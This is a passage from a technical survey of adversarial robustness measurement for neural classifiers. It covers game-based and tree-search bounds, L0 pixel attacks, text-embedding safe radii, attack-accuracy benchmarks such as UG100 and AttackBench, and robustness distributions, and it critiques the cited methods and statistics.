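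However, the test can't succeed at every grid point in a region that contains a misclassified one. Such a region has two neighbouring grid points that the network classifies differently. For both to pass, the margin between the two classes would have to change by more than 2K·h from one point to the other. But the points are only τ apart, so the margin can change by at most K·τ, which is no more than 2K·h because 2h is never smaller than τ. The theorem as stated therefore applies only to regions where the network classifies every grid point correctly, and there it yields no nearest adversarial example.

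The proof only needs the grid points closer than R to pass the test, which makes the formula usable in more cases. For the one-input network with τ = 0.02, all the grid points closer than 0.3 pass, and 31 evaluations prove that the radius is between 0.29 and 0.3. For L2 distance on a 784-pixel MNIST image, this doesn't work either, because a grid point next to a misclassified one has a margin of at most K·τ and would need more than 14K·τ to pass. If r is the distance to the closest grid point that fails the test, we can still prove a weaker bound, that every input closer than r − h is safe. This bound approaches the true radius as the grid gets finer, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

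### A game with two players

Wu and colleagues organise the search as a game. They first divide the image's pixels into separate groups, called features, for example by how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer. Player I picks a feature, and Player II raises or lowers one pixel value in it by τ. The players take turns until the network's answer changes or the image leaves the search region. Both try to minimise the final distance, so perfect play gives R.

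The game tree is far too large to explore fully. Wu and colleagues put it at roughly 1000^20 positions for small images such as MNIST digits. They therefore approach R from above with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the original image, follow moves that have led to short distances before, with some preference for moves it has rarely tried.
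2. At the edge of the explored tree, add the possible next moves.
3. From each new position, play random moves until the game ends.
4. Pass the resulting distance back up the tree, and remember the closest adversarial example.

DeepGame computes the lower bound with A*, a search method that expands the most promising position first. It scores each position by its distance from the original image plus the margin divided by K. The second term never overestimates the remaining distance to an adversarial example. Once A* has explored every position up to some depth without finding an adversarial example, DeepGame reports the distance at that depth as the lower bound.

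Wu and colleagues assume that all positions at the same depth are equally far from the original image. This isn't true for L2 distance, because two steps on one pixel value move the image by 2τ, while one step on each of two pixel values moves it by √2·τ. So only the smallest distance at each depth is a safe bound.

### How close the bounds came

For one MNIST image of a 4, the L2 upper bound fell to 2.84 after a few iterations, while the lower bound reached only 0.012. Each step of the upper search took minutes. Steps of the lower search took minutes at first, but hours once the tree had grown. The gap between the bounds widened when Wu and colleagues let more features vary but kept the number of iterations the same.

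The 0.012 within which they describe the image as absolutely safe is a lower bound on R, not on the maximum safe radius. Even their own formula requires subtracting h first, which is 14τ for this image. A complete search reaches an L2 distance of 14τ only after 196 steps, and no computer could explore the tree to that depth. The guarantee also depends on K, and one source they suggest for K is DeepGO's estimate, which is not a proved constant.

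A competitive version of the game measures how robust individual features are. Player I tries to maximize the final distance by choosing features in which adversarial examples are hard to reach. On a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship with ten features, the upper bound on this maximum fell from 2.38 to 1.75 in three iterations, so every feature was vulnerable beyond an L2 distance of 1.75. On a "speed limit 70" sign, changing a single pixel was enough to change the classification in each of five features. Wu and colleagues count at least one other feature as robust because Monte Carlo tree search found no adversarial example in it, but a failed random search doesn't prove that none exists.

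They also compared DeepGame with other programs that search for adversarial examples, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a limit of ten minutes and L0 distance. For this test they exaggerated the estimates in A*, which finds adversarial examples faster but gives up the lower bound. The table shows the average number of changed pixels and the average time per image:

| Program | MNIST pixels | MNIST time (s) | CIFAR-10 pixels | CIFAR-10 time (s) |
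|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

All of these are upper bounds found by attacks. They show that DeepGame is a good attack under L0 distance, but not how close any of the programs came to the minimum distance.

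Wu and colleagues tested traffic images separately, on a network that had won a competition for recognising traffic lights from dashboard cameras. Each input has 37,632 values, and changing an average of 4.85 of them altered the network's answer. In one image, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. When they aimed specifically for "green", they succeeded on all 500 images that the network had not already classified as green, with an average L0 distance of 3.23.

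### Counting changed pixels

DeepGame's guarantees don't extend to L0 distance, because a pixel can jump from black to white and still count as one change. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduces L0-TRE for this case. Small L0 distances matter in practice because a speck of dirt may alter only a few pixels. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, 2020) shows that changing a single pixel can cause the traffic-sign error described earlier.

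L0-TRE works in rounds. Round t considers every group of t pixels:

1. For each group, try all combinations of a few sampled values while the other pixels keep their original values. Record the combination that lowers the network's confidence in the original class the most.
2. Sort the groups by the size of this drop.
3. Check the combination with the largest drop. If the network still gives the original answer, conclude that no change to t pixels can alter it.
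4. For an upper bound, apply the recorded changes one after another, starting with the largest drop, until the answer changes. Then undo any changes that turn out to be unnecessary.

If there were only two classes and each pixel affected the margin independently of the others, the first round would find the smallest number of pixels. Later rounds are needed because pixels interact, but the number of evaluations grows quickly. An MNIST image has 784 single pixels, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three. With four sampled values per pixel, the first round takes 3,136 evaluations and the second about 4.9 million. L0-TRE runs many of these evaluations at once on a graphics processor.

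The lower bound is less reliable than Ruan and colleagues state. Suppose the group that lowers the original class's confidence most leaves it at 40% and two other classes at 30% each, so the network's answer stays the same. Another group may lower the original class only to 45% but raise one other class to 55%, which changes the answer. L0-TRE ranks that group second and doesn't check it for the lower bound, so it can miss an adversarial example it has already computed. Checking the answer for every group would avoid this and need no further network evaluations.

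Sampling also introduces error, because with a step of 0.25, a pixel value can be up to 0.125 away from the nearest sample. Ruan and colleagues bound this error with a Lipschitz constant, but they don't account for it when testing the lower bound. A lower bound from L0-TRE is therefore an estimate unless the remaining margin is larger than the error. The error doesn't affect the upper bounds.

Finding the L0 radius is NP-hard, which follows from the 3-SAT translation described earlier. An L0 ball of radius n lets every input take any value between 0 and 1, so it contains an adversarial example exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Ruan and colleagues also set out to prove NP-hardness, but their proof only adds up the steps of a grid search over every group of pixels, which comes to (1 + 1/ε)^n for a step size of ε. A faster method might exist, so this count doesn't establish NP-hardness.

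### Averaging over a test set

Ruan and colleagues define a network's global robustness as the mean distance from each image in a test set to its nearest adversarial example. Averaging the lower bounds for the individual images gives a lower bound on this mean, and averaging their upper bounds gives an upper bound. L0-TRE reports the midpoint between these two averages as its estimate and half the gap as the possible error.

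An experiment on a small network for MNIST digits reduced to 14×14 pixels used 5,300 images and three rounds. The estimate was 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 at the end. The first round took less than a tenth of a second per image. The bounds met quickly for most images. In the worst case shown, the first upper bound was 27 pixels, but the gap between the bounds fell from 26 to 1 in the second round.

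A mean of 2.1 is small compared with what people tolerate. In an earlier experiment that Ruan and colleagues cite, nearly all of 349 participants could still recognise images with up to 5.61% of the pixels changed, about 44 pixels in a full-size MNIST digit. Ruan and colleagues' algorithm reports the largest number of pixels that can always change safely, which is one less than the distance used to define global robustness. This difference matters when averages are around two. The mean also doesn't show how vulnerable the weakest images are, which requires the distribution of radii.

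L0-TRE also ranked seven MNIST networks by robustness, and the order did not follow their test accuracy. The networks with accuracies of 97.75% and 98.38% were more robust than those with 99.13% and 99.41%. The comparison used 1,000 images and two rounds.

For large photograph classifiers, Ruan and colleagues ran only the first round. On one image, the bounds for AlexNet met at two pixels, while the estimate for VGG-16 was 15. If 15 is the midpoint they define between the two bounds, the radius is still poorly constrained, because the lower bound can be at most 2 after one round and the upper bound must therefore be about 28.

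### Video

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) adapt DeepGame to video. They measure distance between optical flows, which describe how each pixel appears to move from one frame to the next. Player I picks the flow between two frames, and Player II changes parts of it. They compute the upper bound with a gradient search instead of Monte Carlo tree search.

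The tested network combines convolutional layers with an LSTM to recognise actions in short clips. For a clip of a hammer throw, the L2 upper bound reached 5,670.31 after 20 iterations, and the lower bound reached 52.95 after 1,000. The network classified the adversarial clip at the upper bound as "front crawl" with 99.86% confidence. The upper bound is still more than 100 times the lower bound, although computing the gradients alone took about half an hour per frame.

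These distances are hard to interpret because two different videos can have almost the same optical flow. Wu and Kwiatkowska point out that making a frame brighter hardly changes the flow, so a video can change considerably while its flow distance stays close to zero. A safe radius in flow therefore covers changes to the motion, but not every change to the pixels. The proof also has a gap, because the grid step has to be small enough in terms of the network's input, but the grid is in flow space, and Wu and Kwiatkowska leave open how distances in the two are related.

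They handled brightness separately, by changing all of a frame's pixels together and measuring distance between the videos themselves. The lower bound was 548.68 after ten iterations. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, brightening one 224×224 colour frame by one level moves it by 388, so this bound allows one frame to brighten by less than one and a half levels.

### Text and the space between words

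A network usually converts each word of a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be adjusted much like pixel values. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, define the maximum safe radius of a text as its distance to the decision boundary in embedding space when only chosen words may change. They take lower bounds from POPQORN for LSTMs and from CNN-Cert, a similar linear-bounding tool, for convolutional networks. For upper bounds, they use Monte Carlo tree search to replace words with nearby ones of a suitable part of speech.

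These are their averages for changes to a single word, over 100 texts per dataset. The embeddings have 50 dimensions and come from GloVe, which places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. The largest possible distance between two embeddings is 1.

| Dataset | Lower bound | Upper bound | Words with a successful replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.018 | 0.951 | 5.1% |
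| AG News (news topics) | 0.005 | 0.898 | 10.8% |
| SST (short film reviews) | 0.007 | 0.646 | 37.4% |
| NEWS (news topics) | 0.001 | 0.679 | 34.0% |

The gap looks very large because the upper bounds include a value of 1 for every word where the search failed. For the words it replaced successfully, the upper bounds average about 0.04 to 0.06, and the gap is nearer to a factor of ten on most of the datasets.

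The usual objection to such a radius is that almost every point in a ball of embeddings represents no word, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points in a continuous space. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that the ball contains meaningless texts. The nearest adversarial point may therefore be something nobody could write, and the nearest adversarial text may be much farther away. A small ball may even contain no word other than the original, in which case the guarantee covers no actual word substitution.

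The lower bound is still valid, since a proof that covers every point in the ball also covers the words among them. It is most useful when the ball is large enough to contain the whole vocabulary. On some IMDB reviews, La Malfa and colleagues proved that replacing a particular word with any other word could not change the classifier's answer. They used simple, low-dimensional embeddings trained together with the classifier. The bounds shrank quickly as dimensions were added. On SST, the average fell from 0.278 with five dimensions to 0.002 with 100.

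When only one word changes, testing every replacement directly avoids the objection. Testing a 25-word review with 10,000 possible replacements for each word takes 250,000 runs of the network and gives the exact answer for that vocabulary. Changing two words at once takes 30 billion runs, so proofs that cover many replacements together become worthwhile again. La Malfa and colleagues cite earlier work that used interval arithmetic to do this for word substitutions.

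Even when the search is restricted to real words, nearby words can have opposite meanings. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so GloVe places them close together. In one review, the search replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and the network reasonably changed its answer from negative to positive. Other replacements caused clearer errors. For example, replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" changed the network's answer from positive to negative.

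Counter-fitting addresses this by moving the embeddings of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. It raised the lower bounds by up to a factor of two for low-dimensional embeddings, but helped much less for high-dimensional ones. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that for high-dimensional embeddings like GloVe's, distance alone may not capture enough of a word's meaning, and that a better measure would have to account for context. Their experiments cover small convolutional networks and LSTMs, and they leave attention-based networks, the type behind current language models, to future work.

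## UG100: measuring attacks against exact distances

Attacks are usually the only practical way to estimate a maximum safe radius on large networks, so it matters how accurate their estimates are. Marro and Lombardi measured this by running seven attacks and MIPVerify on the same images, and published the results as the dataset UG100. Carlini and colleagues' 2017 test with Reluplex covered only 90 targets per network. Marro and Lombardi used more than 2,000 images per network and accepted any wrong class, so each exact distance is the image's maximum safe radius.

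### Networks, attacks and solver

The images came from the test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, about 2,300 from each. For each dataset, Marro and Lombardi designed three small networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They trained each design in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training combined with pruning and a penalty on ReLUs that switch near the training images. The third method makes networks easier to verify.

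Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks contained Carlini–Wagner (CW), PGD, the similar basic iterative method (BIM), DeepFool, the Brendel–Bethge attack, the single-step fast gradient method, and plain random noise. All used L-infinity distance. Some attacks normally return the last adversarial example they reach, so they changed these to return the closest one found. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example that any attack found.

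They then enlarged this distance by at least 5%, to allow for numerical errors, and gave it to MIPVerify as the limit of its search. The solver had up to two hours per image. The whole experiment, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours, or just over one core-hour for each combination of image and network. A faster version of the attack pool processed everything in about eight hours on one desktop computer.

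### How close the attacks came

On average, the pool's mean distance was 4.09% above the exact one on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. The faster pool did about as well, with 4.65% and 2.04%. The individual networks varied more, as Marro and Lombardi report in their appendix:

| Network | ReLUs | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error, adversarial with pruning | Images solved to optimality |
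|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 100 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 82–99.6% |
| MNIST B | 256 | 3.4% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 75–86% |
| MNIST C | 288 | 4.5% | 8.8% | 4.8% | 86–97% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1,800 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 81–93% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 980 | 1.4% | 3.2% | 1.4% | 56–82% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 464 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 100% |

In all six designs, the error was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues saw no such difference, but they compared only 35 runs. The effect is small. On MNIST C, where it is largest in absolute terms, relying on the attacks alone would overstate the improvement from adversarial training by about 4%.

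The pool was much more accurate than any single attack. On MNIST, the best single attack, BIM, overestimated the distance by 10.9%, and CW overestimated it by 17.5%. On CIFAR-10, the best was DeepFool, with an error of 6.1%. An attack that is inaccurate alone can still improve the pool, because it may succeed on images where the others fail. Brendel–Bethge had an error of 18.5% on MNIST, yet removing it raised the pool's error from 4.1% to 6.8%, the largest increase from removing any one attack. Removing the fast gradient method or random noise made no measurable difference.

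Marro and Lombardi also found that the pool's distance was within 1/255 of the exact one on about 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. A step of 1/255 is the smallest possible change to a pixel in an 8-bit image. The distances on CIFAR-10 are only a few steps, so an error of one step can still be large relative to the distance. PGD alone came within one step on 77% of CIFAR-10 images, yet it overestimated the average distance by 19%. On MNIST, it came within one step on only 52% of images, although its error was only 11%.

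### Correcting a predictable error

If an attack always overestimated the distance by exactly 10%, we could divide its result by 1.1 to get the exact distance. Marro and Lombardi therefore tested how well a straight line predicts the exact distance from the pool's distance. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in the exact distance that the line accounts for. R² averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10.

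An attack can greatly overestimate the exact distance and still predict it well. Random noise on CIFAR-10 needed about 13 times the exact distance to change a network's answer, but a linear fit to its results still had an R² of 0.91. The Brendel–Bethge attack, with its slower settings, overestimated by a factor of six and had an R² of only 0.17, so no simple correction would make its estimates accurate.

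With an R² of 0.992, the remaining errors have a standard deviation about 9% as large as that of the exact distances (the square root of 1 − 0.992), and a few images can be much further off. Marro and Lombardi also fitted lines designed to err on one side. The most cautious line is meant to overestimate the exact distance for only 1% of images. On images not used for fitting, it did so for between 0.9% and 1.3% of them in 35 of 36 tests, and for 4.1% in the other.

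Such a correction is useful for estimating the average radius of a test set, but it can't prove anything about a particular image. In the one-input network, for example, the gradient attack stops at 0.4, and dividing by 1.04 gives 0.385, but the true radius is 0.3. Marro and Lombardi fitted a separate line for each network using that network's exact distances, which nobody can compute for a large network. Using a line from another network is risky because the average error ranges from 0.3% to 8.8% even within this experiment.

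### Flagging inputs close to the boundary

Marro and Lombardi's interest in predictable attacks came from a defence they call Counter-Attack, which attacks every input the network receives. If the attack finds another input within a chosen distance ε that gets a different answer, the defence flags the original input, which then goes to a person or a slower, more robust model. Otherwise, the network's answer stands.

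This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker moves a genuine input x by at most ε to x′, which the network classifies differently. Since x is also within ε of x′, an exact attack on x′ must find a distance of at most ε, and the defence flags x′.

In the one-input network with ε = 0.1, an attacker can move x = −0.25 to x′ = −0.32. The margin changes from 0.5 to −0.2, so the attack succeeds against the plain network. But the network's answer changes back just to the right of −0.3, only 0.02 from x′, so the defence flags x′.

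The defence would also flag the genuine input −0.25, because it lies 0.05 from the boundary. The method's drawback is that it flags every genuine input whose maximum safe radius is at most ε, which could be most of them for a network with small radii. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend using it in addition to robust training, which reduces the number of flagged inputs.

The theorem is stated for attacks of radius "greater than or equal to" ε, but the proof covers radii up to ε. A larger move can succeed: from −0.25, the attacker could go to −0.41, where every input within 0.1 is misclassified and the defence finds nothing to flag. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such a point is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that most researchers believe is harder than NP. The attacker needs an input for which *all* nearby inputs get the same wrong answer, so checking even one candidate means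 solving a verification problem. This is also a worst-case result, and Marro and Lombardi expect the attack to be easy in practice when the attacker's radius is much larger than ε.

If the defence uses an ordinary attack, it raises no false alarms but can miss a nearby boundary, so the guarantee fails. If it uses a certified lower bound and accepts an input only when the bound exceeds ε, the guarantee holds, but the defence flags some inputs unnecessarily. An exact method avoids both errors, but it takes about an hour of computing per input, which is too slow for most uses.

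The high R² values do not close this gap, because Marro and Lombardi measured them on ordinary test images, while the defence has to measure distances from inputs that an attacker has chosen. The attacker can search for inputs on which the pool fails, so an error that affects 1% of test images may affect all of the attacker's inputs.

### How far the results carry

The networks in UG100 are very different from those in practical use. After ordinary training, they classified 90% to 96% of MNIST images correctly but only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images, or 32% to 37% for the pruned CIFAR-10 networks. Five of the six designs have a single layer of ReLUs, and depth may greatly affect an attack's error. In the 2018 comparison with certified bounds described earlier, the CW attack's error was several times larger on the deeper network.

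The averages also leave out every image for which MIPVerify did not prove an optimum, 11.95% of the total on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 B network with ordinary training, this removed 44% of the images. The excluded images may be hard for the attacks as well as for the solver. With Reluplex, attack distances were much larger in the unfinished searches than in the finished ones.

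Some evidence suggests that the omission did not hide a large error. The pool's error averaged 2.5% on the three CIFAR-10 C networks, where MIPVerify solved every image, and 2.0% on the six CIFAR-10 networks with missing images. But the C design has the fewest parameters, so its results may not represent the others. The dataset from *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) would allow a more direct test. According to its public record, it includes MIPVerify's bounds and running times as well as the distances from each attack. Comparing the attack distance with the solver's lower bound for an unsolved image would show the largest error the pool could have made.

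### Ranking attacks without exact distances

For larger networks, even a rough lower bound on the distance is hard to get. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared attack distances with CLEVER scores on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For an adversarially trained network with 28 layers, the average L2 distance was 1.78 from the attacks and 0.40 from CLEVER. The gap is wide, and for 14% of the images the CLEVER score was too high to be a lower bound.

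The usual substitute for the exact distance is the smallest distance that any known attack has found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used it to rank 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Each attack could run the network forwards or backwards at most 2,000 times per image. They score an attack by the area under a curve that shows how many images remain correctly classified as the permitted distance grows. This is equivalent to

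score = sum of max(0, E − d) / sum of (E − d\*),

where d is the attack's distance for an image, d\* is the best distance any attack found for it, and E is the largest d\* in the test set. Both sums run over the images that the network classifies correctly. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%.

An attack can score 94% without coming within 6% of the best distance on every image. Suppose the best distances for three images are 1, 1 and 10, and an attack finds 1.5, 1.5 and 10. It overestimates two of the three distances by half, but its score is (8.5 + 8.5 + 0)/(9 + 9 + 0), or 94%. One very robust image makes E large, so errors on the other images have little effect on the score.

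The best attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 98.4% for L0 distance, 93.2% for L1, 92.9% for L2 and 97.6% for L-infinity. No attack reached 100% for any distance, so each one missed closer examples that another found. A published distance also depends on the software, because the same attack could score very differently in different implementations. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% for L1 distance in its original code and about 26% in a widely used library. The library restarted the attack five times by default instead of once, which used up the permitted runs before the search could try smaller distances. On ImageNet, the original code scored lower for L-infinity, at 39.1% against 97%, because the two versions minimised different functions.

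### Choosing a pool

AttackBench scores attacks one at a time, but the UG100 results show that a weak attack can improve a pool. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) scores whole pools. Its algorithm starts with an empty pool and a fixed number of queries (forward or backward runs of the network). At each step, it gives queries to whichever attack raises the pool's score most per query. It often divides the queries unevenly. With 4,000 queries for L-infinity distance, for example, more than half go to restarts and variants of a single attack, a new version of APGD that searches for the smallest distance directly.

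They built the pools on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. For comparison, they used AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks for measuring accuracy at a fixed radius. These are the average scores on the 13 test networks:

| Distance | AutoAttack | Pool, 4,000 queries | Pool, 12,000 queries | Networks where the larger pool matched or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
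| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

AutoAttack doesn't report minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii per network and interpolated between them, which makes its scores approximate. AutoAttack is normally used at a single L-infinity radius, and there it was still slightly stronger than the larger pool, which matched or beat it on only five of the 13 networks. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 32.2% of images correctly classified and the pool left 33.1%. The pool therefore missed an adversarial example within that radius for at least nine of the 1,000 images, although its score on this network was 99.4%.

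All these scores are relative to the available attacks, and UG100 can be used to estimate how much error such a comparison misses. On MNIST, BIM's distances were 10.9% above the exact ones but only about 6.5% above the pool's, so a comparison with the pool would have missed some 40% of BIM's error. The pool itself would have scored 100% by definition, even on the network where its distances were 8.8% too high.

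The hidden error could be far larger on a network that makes every attack fail in the same way. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. If all the attacks fail together, their distances may still agree closely and their scores may still be high.

This also means that attacks alone cannot prove which of two networks is more robust. Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new network with 4,000 queries and rejecting it if its curve already lies below that of an established network tested with 12,000. They reason correctly that more queries can only make the new network look worse, but a better attack could make the established network look worse still. Both curves are upper bounds, so the true curves may be in the opposite order. Proving that the established network is more robust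 would require a certified lower bound on its radii that exceeds the attack distances on the new one.

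## Critical-epsilon distributions: radii for whole test sets

Marro and Lombardi used exact distances to grade attacks. The same distances, collected over many images, also describe the network by showing what share of the images is safe at each radius. Bosman, Berger and colleagues call the distribution of these distances a critical-epsilon distribution in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025). They computed it for 12 MNIST classifiers, then tried to do the same for adversarially trained networks, colour photographs and traffic signs.

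### What a single radius hides

Robustness studies usually report the share of test images that are safe at one fixed radius. Suppose network A has maximum safe radii of 0.005, 0.013, 0.014 and 0.015 on four images, and network B has 0.005, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. At a radius of 0.012, both networks are safe on 75% of the images. At 0.02, A is safe on none, while B is still safe on 75%.

The ranking of real networks can even reverse as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.012, a common choice in the literature, one of the 12 MNIST networks was safe on all the training images it classified correctly, and another was safe on 93%. At 0.04, the first was safe on 49% and the second on 66%. Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, found the same reversal with 1,000 images. The first network scored 94.8% and the second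 93.9% at 0.012, but at 0.04 the first scored 40.4% and the second 71.9%.

That study also computed a separate distribution for each digit, using 100 images of each. In each of three networks, the distributions differed significantly between digits. A distribution for the whole test set can therefore mask a class that is easy to attack.

### k-binary search

Plain binary search tests one radius at a time, so a single slow query delays every query after it. Bosman and colleagues instead run k queries at once, an approach they adapted from earlier work on searching with delayed and missing answers. The k radii divide the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts.

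For the one-input network, whose maximum safe radius is 0.3, a search with k = 2 and a starting range of 0 to 0.4 first tests radii 0.133 and 0.267. If the verifier proves the larger ball safe first, the program stops the other query, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. The next two radii are 0.311 and 0.356. An adversarial example within 0.311 also lies within 0.356, so it settles both queries, and the range shrinks to between 0.267 and 0.311. If an answer doesn't settle the other query, that query keeps running and the program starts a new one inside the remaining range.

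For MNIST, the program chose from 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399, spaced 0.002 apart, and gave each query one hour. A query that runs out of time or memory can leave a gap. For example, if the verifier proves 0.003 safe, runs out of time at 0.005 and finds an adversarial example at 0.007, the maximum safe radius lies between 0.003 and 0.007, and Bosman and colleagues report 0.003. Their distributions therefore consist of certified lower bounds, which are within 0.002 of the true radius if there is no gap.

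They compared five values of k on the training images. The times are averages per image:

| Queries at once (k) | Queries per image | Elapsed time (h) | Processor time (h) | Out-of-memory errors, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5,643 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 131 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 140 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 86 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 205 |

The radii were the same for every k. Running two queries at once shortened the average search by 31% but used 25% more processor time. Running eight shortened it by 55% but used 2.7 times as much processor time. Searches took longer with 16 queries than with eight, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having less memory.

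The memory errors don't fit that explanation well. About 39% of queries ran out of memory when only one ran at a time, compared with 1% when two ran at once, although a single query should have had the most memory. Bosman and colleagues don't explain this. Some of the advantage over plain binary search may therefore come from whatever caused those failures.

### The shape of the distribution

The 12 MNIST networks are fully connected and have between 100 and about 3,000 ReLUs. Bosman and colleagues used k = 2 and BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on CPUs. They took 100 training images and 100 test images and, for each network, left out the ones it misclassified. This left 1,147 searches on training images and 1,154 on test images. Failed queries left a gap in only 61 of the 2,301 searches. The searches took 8,132 CPU hours in total, or about three and a half hours each.

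The average radius on test images ranged from 0.027 for the least robust network to 0.068 for the most robust. Most images had small radii and a few had much larger ones. Bosman and colleagues therefore tested whether the radii follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms are normally distributed. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of images with a radius below each value to the share expected under a log-normal distribution, and measures the largest difference. For 11 of the 12 networks, this difference was too small to reject a log-normal distribution at the 5% level.

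This doesn't prove that the radii are log-normal. With 100 images, the two curves can be almost 14 percentage points apart at some radius before the standard test rejects the match. Fitting the theoretical curve to the same radii, as Bosman and colleagues do in their plots, lets even larger departures go undetected. The test is also least sensitive at the ends of the distribution, including the lower end, where the most vulnerable images are.

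Bosman and colleagues computed radii for a larger sample of another 400 training images on five of the networks, and this time the test did not support log-normality. They argue that the test is too strict for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid. The grid may be partly responsible, since roughly 5% of the images can share a single grid radius on the networks with the narrowest distributions. But a larger sample also makes the test better at detecting real departures from log-normality. It is safer to conclude that a log-normal curve is a good approximation, but it is doubtful that it fits exactly.

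According to Bosman and colleagues, J. Liu and co-authors (2023) used an incomplete verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and found that the radii of some networks seemed to follow a normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues say that their own results contradict this. However, the two studies measured different things and used different networks. An incomplete verifier gives certified lower bounds, which can fall short of the true radius by a different amount on each image, and this may change the shape of the distribution.

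A normal distribution can't be exactly right, because it allows negative radii. The least robust of the 12 networks has a mean radius of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.024 on the 400 images, so a normal distribution would put about 12% of its radii below zero. For a network with a mean of 0.039 and a standard deviation of 0.017, it would put only about 1% below zero, so it might fit quite well. Bosman and colleagues don't report how well a normal distribution fits their radii.

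### Training images, test images and other networks

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images on any of the 12 networks. They suggest that computing the distribution for the training set is enough to assess a network.

Their averages suggest a small difference that the significance test could not detect. The mean radius was 3% to 11% lower on the test images for ten of the networks, and equal for the other two. With about 100 images in each group, the two curves would have to be nearly 20 percentage points apart to differ significantly. The ten results are not independent, because the networks share the same images, and these test images may have been harder. But in the per-class study, which used 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, the difference was significant for one of the three networks.

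Bosman and colleagues also tested whether an image that is easy to attack on one network is easy to attack on another. They ranked the images by radius on each network and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all pairs of networks, the correlation averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. The highest on training images was 0.82, between two six-layer networks, one twice as wide as the other. The lowest was 0.18, between the two networks that changed places between 0.012 and 0.04. Exact radii from one network are therefore a poor guide to which images are vulnerable on a very different one.

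### The effect of adversarial training

Bosman and colleagues retrained the least robust and the most robust of the 12 networks in two ways. One used the single-step fast gradient method (FGSM) with a radius of 0.2, and the other used PGD with a radius of 0.3. These are the results on test images:

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Mean proved radius | Searches with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 ReLUs | ordinary | 75.7% | 0.03 | 5% |
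| 512 ReLUs | FGSM | 91.0% | 0.17 | 31% |
| 512 ReLUs | PGD | 80.2% | 0.27 | 35% |
| About 3,000 ReLUs | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.07 | 19% |
| About 3,000 ReLUs | FGSM | 97.8% | 0.22 | 36% |
| About 3,000 ReLUs | PGD | 78.2% | 0.29 | 31% |

The gaps averaged 0.003 or less, too small to explain the improvement. The whole distribution moved to larger radii, not just the part with the most vulnerable images, and in most cases it no longer fit a log-normal curve.

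The means cover only correctly classified images, which favours the PGD version of the larger network. It classified 77 of the 100 test images correctly, while the FGSM version classified all 100 correctly. If misclassified images are given a radius of zero, both means are 0.22, but the two versions still differ at large radii. Bosman and colleagues also ran PGD attacks on the full test set, which give an upper bound on the share of safe images. At a radius of 0.2, the FGSM version still classified 64.7% of images correctly under attack, and the PGD version 68.0%. At 0.3, the figures were 15.4% and 63.2%.

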